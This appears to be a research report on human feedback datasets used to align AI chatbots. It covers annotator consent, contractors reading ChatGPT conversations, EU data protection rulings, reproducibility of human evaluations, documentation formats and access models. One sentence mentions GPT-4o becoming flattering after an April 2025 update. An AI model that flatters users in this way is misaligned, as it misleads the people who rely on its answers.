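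Universities usually require an ethics board to review research on people. ETH Zurich's board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues, and Wen and Li's institution approved theirs as "exempt". In the United States, "exempt" means the research falls into a category with lighter oversight, not that the board found no possible harm. Companies that collect feedback for their own products often don't have to seek a review. If the documentation named the reviewing body, or stated that there was none, outsiders would know whether anyone independent had looked at the consent form.

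### Vendor contracts that forbid publication

Even if every annotator consents, the vendor's contract may forbid publishing the data. Lambert warns that this ban is often in the fine print of the default terms. Teams are short of time when they sign, and they have little bargaining power because good vendors have more demand than they can meet and tend to favour large customers and famous names. A small order might cost around $500,000 and arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, so a team that discovers the clause at the end has already spent the money.

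A contract clause that restricts release of the data protects the vendor's business but does nothing in itself for annotators' privacy. Even if the vendor permits release, the annotators may have agreed only to the vendor's own terms. A developer that hopes to publish therefore needs to negotiate the right to release the data before collection starts, and require the vendor to use a consent form that mentions publication. Outside firms recruited the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, and NVIDIA still released the dataset, so vendors can evidently be persuaded to allow publication.

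### Whether public posting is consent

Some projects use text that people have already made public, such as the coding sessions in AgentLogs and SWE-chat. Supporters can argue that anyone could already read the material, and that asking thousands of people individually for consent would make most such research impossible.

The privacy researchers took a stricter view of their own data. Lermen and colleagues wrote that their real user profiles, though publicly available, "should not be made available as research artifacts". Wen and Li would not release their interviews, even though they were based on posts in which people had deliberately given their names.

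People can edit or delete their public posts, but they lose that control over any copy included in a dataset. The dataset may also combine a post with other material in ways the writer never expected. A licence doesn't resolve these problems, because it establishes whether others may copy the text, not whether the writer expected researchers to study their behaviour.

Treating a post as consent is easiest to justify when the person chose to publish that kind of record and knew that others would reuse it, and hardest when a website made the record public by default. Publishers can avoid some of the harm in the second case by releasing links or row numbers instead of the text, so that deleted posts drop out. But then two teams that download the data a year apart will not have the same dataset.

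### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations for a feedback project (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Most of the affected users had probably never heard of the project. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and criticizes several possible responses. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

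Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user, which can include earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. Contractors need this summary to judge personalized responses, but it is also the field most likely to identify someone.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a small model that masks personal information and that OpenAI has also released for others to use. Cox points out that OpenAI itself warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references. Wen and Li did not test the filter, but even if it removed every name and address, it would leave in details that could identify someone, such as a mention of the island's only dialysis unit.

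404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication and later pointed to a help page, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). As of December 2026, OpenAI's page on consumer data states that authorized staff and service providers may access content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on content from business accounts. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have opted in, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

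Users can opt out only if they know there is something to opt out of. One person who works with the prompts told Cox they doubted users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. That is only one opinion, but the requests for secrecy in some prompts support it.

American courts may have to decide whether such terms are enough. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in an earlier suit over the disclosure of prompts, OpenAI argued that the user had consented by accepting its privacy policy. If courts accept that argument, the legal standard for consent will be much lower than an informed annotator would expect.

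Outsiders would need records of user conversations to explain why GPT-4o became flattering after its April 2025 update. Contractors' access to such conversations has already drawn objections, even though contractors work under confidentiality rules. Publishing the conversations with dates and a code for each user would expose people far more.

### The duty to inform under European law

Constantin connects the reports to a judgment that arose from the 2017 collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. After the collapse, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. According to Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*, the SRB gave each comment a random 33-character code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.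 The SRB kept the key that linked codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The arrangement closely resembles a preference dataset with annotator codes. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025, and its press release, the CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), sets out three findings that matter for feedback data:

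- Personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who hold them, so the comments related to their authors.
- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. Someone without the key may be unable to identify the people concerned.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when an organization collects the data. It depends on whether that organization can identify them, not on whether the recipient can.

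EDPS v SRB arose under a regulation for EU institutions. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies, has the same definition of personal data and the same relevant duties, so the ruling will influence how courts read it too.

Constantin concludes that it doesn't matter whether a contractor could identify who wrote a ChatGPT prompt, because OpenAI's duty arose when it collected the conversation. This follows from the ruling. The court did not consider whether OpenAI met that duty, and the answer depends on the content and clarity of OpenAI's notices at the time.

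The ruling also applies to annotators. A written reason for a vote is plainly an opinion, and a choice between two responses probably is too. A developer that holds the key to its annotator codes can identify the people behind them, so for that developer the votes are likely to be personal data. Someone who downloads the public file without the key may, like Deloitte, be unable to identify them, but the publisher can't rely on this now that a language model can link some transcripts to their authors for less than a dollar. In either case, the developer has to tell annotators who will receive their data when it collects their votes. If it later decides to publish but its notice didn't mention publication, replacing names with codes doesn't correct the omission.

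## Documentation, versions and controlled access

Other research teams rely on a paper and its documentation to learn how a project collected its annotators' votes. Most papers leave out much of what those teams would need to know.

### What papers report about annotation

In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues measured how often researchers report such details in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes chatbots and translation. They searched papers published in the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025 for phrases such as "human evaluation". They found 1,603 papers with 2,667 annotation tasks, since one paper can have several tasks with different instructions or data.

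| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment of annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The first three rows show roughly who took part and how big the study was. A team repeating the study also needs the last three. For about two thirds of the tasks, the team would have to write its own instructions and could easily ask a different question.

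Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To check its work, the researchers coded 72 other tasks by hand, with at least two people on each paper, and resolved disagreements by discussion. Gemini matched the resolved answers 79.9 per cent of the time, and two people working separately matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time. This comparison slightly favours Gemini, because answers that several people have discussed should contain fewer errors than one person's. Gemini matched the individual coders' first answers 74.8 per cent of the time.

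The human coders disagreed more about categories that papers describe loosely, including recruitment, expertise and whether guidelines were available, so three of the six percentages above are less certain than the others. Coding errors are still unlikely to explain the gap between 90 and 34 per cent. The search phrases were also more likely to find papers that emphasize their human annotation, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be optimistic. Some projects may have trained their annotators without reporting it.

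In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs these venues, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. To look for an effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details it reported. Agreement between annotators, for example, counted only if a task had more than one annotator. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose modestly in 2022 and then rose more slowly. They found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement.

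The checklist may still have helped. ACL based it on one that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2021, so authors may have changed their habits a year early. Four years on either side of the change also provide little data for comparing trends.

Papers that use annotators to build a dataset report more about the annotation process than papers that use them to evaluate a model. Much of the evidence in alignment research comes from model evaluations, such as tests of whether people prefer a new chatbot to an old one, so it tends to be less well documented.

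### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, set out to have several laboratories repeat published human evaluations. They started with 177 NLP papers and removed those that were unsuitable, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than $2,000 in annotator payments. Fewer than 5 per cent of the remaining 116 were repeatable from public information alone, so the team wrote to the authors.

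| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| Full details for at least one experiment | 15 |

Belz and colleagues report that 13 per cent of papers were usable, which matches 15 of the 116 papers. Those 15 would be 8 per cent of the original 177.

The missing details were often basic. The number of participants was unclear in 59 of the 116 papers, and the type of participant was unclear in 37. When authors replied but couldn't help, it was most often because they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some authors at companies refused for business reasons. A developer that plans to answer questions about its dataset by email should expect to lose staff and files in the same way within a few years.

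Belz and colleagues picked six experiments to repeat and found faults in five of them before collecting any new judgments. In the later *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz report flaws in every experiment they selected. In some cases, researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs. A dataset with the right fields would reveal most of the faults that Belz and colleagues list.

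| Fault | Field that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Published scores were wrong | Individual votes |
| The paper and the files had different numbers of items | Full list of items |
| Researchers meant to shuffle the items but didn't | Order in which each annotator saw them |
| Annotators did very unequal amounts of work, contrary to the paper | Annotator codes |
| People who failed an attention check had to stop, but their earlier answers stayed in | Results of the checks, exclusion rules |
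| Researchers settled differences by favouring one participant | Individual votes, annotator codes and the rule for combining votes |

Faults like these are a problem for a second team trying to repeat an experiment. If the team leaves unshuffled items as they were, it repeats the bias, but if it shuffles them, it is no longer running the same experiment. Belz and colleagues therefore now correct and standardize an experiment, have it run twice, and compare the two new results with each other instead. This tests whether the corrected method gives stable results, but it no longer tests the published finding.

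For single scores, they measure how close two results are with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

Suppose 68 per cent of annotators prefer a new model in one study and 60 per cent in the next. The mean is 64 and the standard deviation is 5.7, so the coefficient of variation is about 9 per cent (before a correction for small samples). Results of 54 and 46 per cent give a coefficient of about 11 per cent, which is only slightly higher, but most annotators in the second study now prefer the old model. To catch such reversals, the team also lists each conclusion and whether the repeat study confirmed it.

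A companion review, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), found "worryingly low" reproducibility of both scores and conclusions. But some repeats succeed. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) partly repeated a study of automatic fact-checking as part of ReproNLP, a shared project in which research groups repeat human evaluations. People ranked three explanations for each of 40 inputs by how well they covered the important points. The new rankings varied slightly from the old ones but supported the main conclusions, as did a re-analysis of the original raw results. The original researchers had provided both the raw results and instructions, which were available for few of the 116 papers. Studies that researchers manage to repeat are therefore probably better run than average, so their success rate can't be applied to the rest.

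### What documentation formats cover

A publisher doesn't have to invent its own documentation. The formats below are among the best known, and each has a different purpose.

| Format | Main use | What the publisher describes |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Any dataset | Motivation, creation, contents, intended uses, distribution, maintenance |
| Data statement | Language data | The language varieties, and the people who produced and annotated the text |
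| CrowdWorkSheets | Labels from crowdworkers | Exact instructions, platform, pay, disagreement, withdrawal |
| Croissant, with its responsible-AI extension | Machine-readable description | Files, columns and licence, plus labels per item and annotators' demographics |

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) is the documentation framework that best fits feedback data. It requires the publisher to provide the exact instructions given to annotators, explain how individual answers became the final labels, and say whether annotators can withdraw. A completed form for HH-RLHF would have shown readers that Anthropic had not defined harm, long before an outside team audited the labels.

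But a completed documentation form can still leave readers unable to check what it says. *CrowdWorkSheets* includes a hypothetical project in which people rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The project discards ratings completed in less than a minimum time, assumes that the remaining careless ratings are random, and leaves further analysis to the dataset's users, who would need to know how long each rating took. The project also collects information about annotators' backgrounds to study disagreement between groups, while taking steps to keep that information from being linked to their ratings. This protects the annotators but prevents outsiders from checking the project's claims about group differences.

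Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for documenting datasets. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, explain that earlier formats rely on unstructured prose, which search engines and training software can't easily use. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), every Croissant file must include a licence. OpenAI's summary data has none. A publisher can also describe each column, and one sentence about the scale would have spared researchers from guessing whether a "confidence" of 1 in OpenAI's file meant strong or weak.

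The extension for responsible AI covers the annotation process, but nearly all its entries are free text. A program can check that a publisher wrote something under "annotation protocol", but not whether another team could follow it. For example, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) describes DICES-350, the part of DICES with 350 conversations, in an entry named "DICES-30", and the format cannot detect the error. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* likewise checks which entries are present before authors submit a dataset to the conference.

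All four formats describe a dataset as a whole, and none of them requires these fields in the data itself:

- a code for the annotator who cast each vote
- the time spent on each item
- the position of each response on the screen
- discarded votes, with the reason for each
- the model and settings behind each response
- the version of the instructions that applied to each vote.

Croissant can describe any of these columns if the publisher includes them. Since version 1.1, a column can also point to a shared definition (MLCommons, 2026). If publishers agreed on a shared definition for preference strength, software could combine datasets without treating a scale from −3 to 3 as one from 1 to 9.

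Belz and colleagues noticed that authors often believed they had described everything when another reader could still misunderstand the description. They suggest a simple test in which a third party fills in the form to see where they get stuck. For a feedback dataset, a developer could give a colleague only the public files and ask them to set up the annotation task again.

### What disclosure laws require

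The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers all stages of training, including alignment. It includes a question about whether the developer trained on data from users' interactions with its model, which the developer can answer without describing any annotators, instructions or votes.

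California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is slightly more specific. Developers of generative AI must post a high-level summary of the datasets they used for training, including fine-tuning and testing. The summary must include the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, whether the data include personal information and, for labelled data, the types of labels. A line such as "one to ten million comparisons, labelled by preference" would probably satisfy the requirement on labels, but it would not give researchers enough information to repeat a study.

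Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, developers of those systems will also have to document their labelling procedures. Authorities can ask to see this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it.

### Revision codes and change logs

SWE-chat roughly tripled in size between its first and second versions, and several of its main results changed, so the dataset's name alone doesn't identify the data behind a finding. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) avoids this problem by citing revision f66cca95 and listing its contents (5,851 sessions, 14,459 commits and 205 repositories). The paper uses this revision to study how much of a coding agent's work appears in the agent's final report (about one action in eleven). Someone who repeated the analysis on the newest files could get a different answer, but would know that the data had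 changed.

Codes like this usually come from Git, a system for tracking changes to files, which calculates each code from the files' contents and history. Changing a single vote produces a new code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count Claude Code in 82.9 per cent of the sessions, while SWE-chat reports 85 per cent for its first version, which also had 205 repositories. The two teams may have counted differently, or the files may have changed slightly in between. The code could help resolve this small discrepancy, because anyone can download the revision it identifies and count again.

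The analysis needs to be documented as carefully as the data. In each result file, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich record the code version, the settings, the random seed and the dated version of the language model that read the transcripts. They offer the code and derived data on request and promise a public release. The public release matters more, because 61 per cent of the authors Belz and colleagues contacted never replied.

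MLCommons strongly recommends a checksum for each file, which is a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. A researcher can recalculate it after downloading, and a mismatch means the file has changed. Croissant also has a three-part version number, which is recommended. A publisher of feedback data could raise the last part for corrections to the documentation, the middle part for new votes, and the first part for changes to existing votes or their removal.

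A revision code or checksum shows that a dataset has changed, but readers need a change log to find out how. A useful entry would be "removed 412 comparisons after withdrawals; recalculated 1,050 overall scores; instructions unchanged". A researcher whose result had shifted could then tell whether to look at the missing rows or the new scores.

Datasets that grow continuously, such as votes from a public website, are harder to cite. For these "live" datasets, MLCommons advises publishers to omit checksums for files that will still change, and not to raise the version number merely because new data arrive. Two teams could therefore cite the same version and have different rows. MLCommons suggests selecting rows by date, but this fails if the publisher has replaced dates with relative times to protect annotators. In another of its examples, which suits feedback data better, the publisher puts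 each day's data in a separate file and never adds to it afterwards. Monthly files of votes would also work, and a paper could list the months it used.

### Removal notices

Withdrawals break this arrangement because the publisher has to edit an old file. A removal notice should give the date, the general reason and the number of rows removed. Obi and colleagues mention an existing framework for documenting datasets that publishers have retired altogether.

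Publishing a new version of a dataset can expose a person who withdrew from it. Suppose one HH-RLHF worker asked Anthropic to delete their conversations. Anyone with both versions could compare them and find the missing rows, which would link that worker's conversations to one another as if the dataset had included an annotator code. A publisher can reduce this risk by removing several people's rows together, perhaps twice a year, though each person then has to wait longer.

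The old copies would remain in circulation. By 2024, people had downloaded HH-RLHF at least 109,200 times from one website, according to Obi and colleagues.

### Open files, gated files and access through the holder

Open files let anyone re-analyse the published fields, retrain a reward model and audit the data without the developer's approval. They still can't tell whether the public file is the one the developer trained on, or what the developer removed before publishing it.

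Gated access allows the same checks for people whom the publisher approves or who accept its conditions. The publisher then has a list of recipients and can notify them of withdrawals. It can forbid attempts to identify annotators, but it can't control downloaded copies, so it can only punish a breach afterwards. Gating also lets the publisher turn critics down. Fixed criteria, a deadline for decisions and a public count of refusals would make such refusals harder to hide. Croissant 1.1 can encode permissions and restrictions in machine-readable form, which helps honest users follow the rules but doesn't enforce them.

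A developer that can't hand over its records may still be able to run an outsider's analysis on them. The outsider tests a program on an invented file with the same columns, then sends the program to the developer, which runs it on the real records and returns only the results. This could work for the companies that refused Belz and colleagues for business reasons. It could show, for example, whether a reward model predicts older annotators' votes as well as younger ones'. The developer could also retrain a model this way and report its accuracy.

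The developer has to check the results before returning them, because totals that are harmless separately can reveal a person's vote when combined. If 14 of 20 women preferred response A, and 13 of the 19 women under 65 did, then the one woman aged 65 or over preferred A. Setting a minimum group size for each question would not be enough, since both groups are fairly large.

The outsider, in turn, has to trust that the developer ran the program on the complete data. If part of the dataset is public, the program can report results for that part separately so that the outsider can check them. The developer can also publish a checksum of the private file before seeing any questions. The checksum reveals nothing useful about a large file, but anyone who later gets access can use it to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

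Brundage and colleagues argue for letting outside assessors work inside the company. An assessor with this access can compare the original annotation logs with the public release, read the discarded votes and see which data went into a particular reward model, none of which is possible from public files. But everyone else has only the assessor's report, possibly redacted, and other researchers can't repeat the work without similar access. Permission to test a model or interview staff doesn't necessarily include access to its feedback data, so the agreement has to mention the logs, the annotator codes and the discarded votes. The company's privacy promises to annotators and users also have to allow for an assessor reading these records.

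| Access | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open files | Any result that depends only on the published fields | That the file matches the data the developer collected and used |
| Gated files | The same, if the publisher approves them | The same; other readers also rely on the approved researchers |
| Analysis by the holder | Totals, group comparisons and retraining results | That the holder ran the program on the full data |
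| Assessor inside the company | Original logs, discarded votes, the data behind a given model | The assessor's account and the company's choice of what to show |

Re-collecting votes depends much less on access to the old ones. If the original conversations are private, a new team can test the finding on new conversations, though these might then explain a different result. To compare the two studies, the team needs only the old study's results and some measure of their uncertainty. A developer can therefore keep every vote private and still let others test its finding on new people, if it publishes its full procedure.
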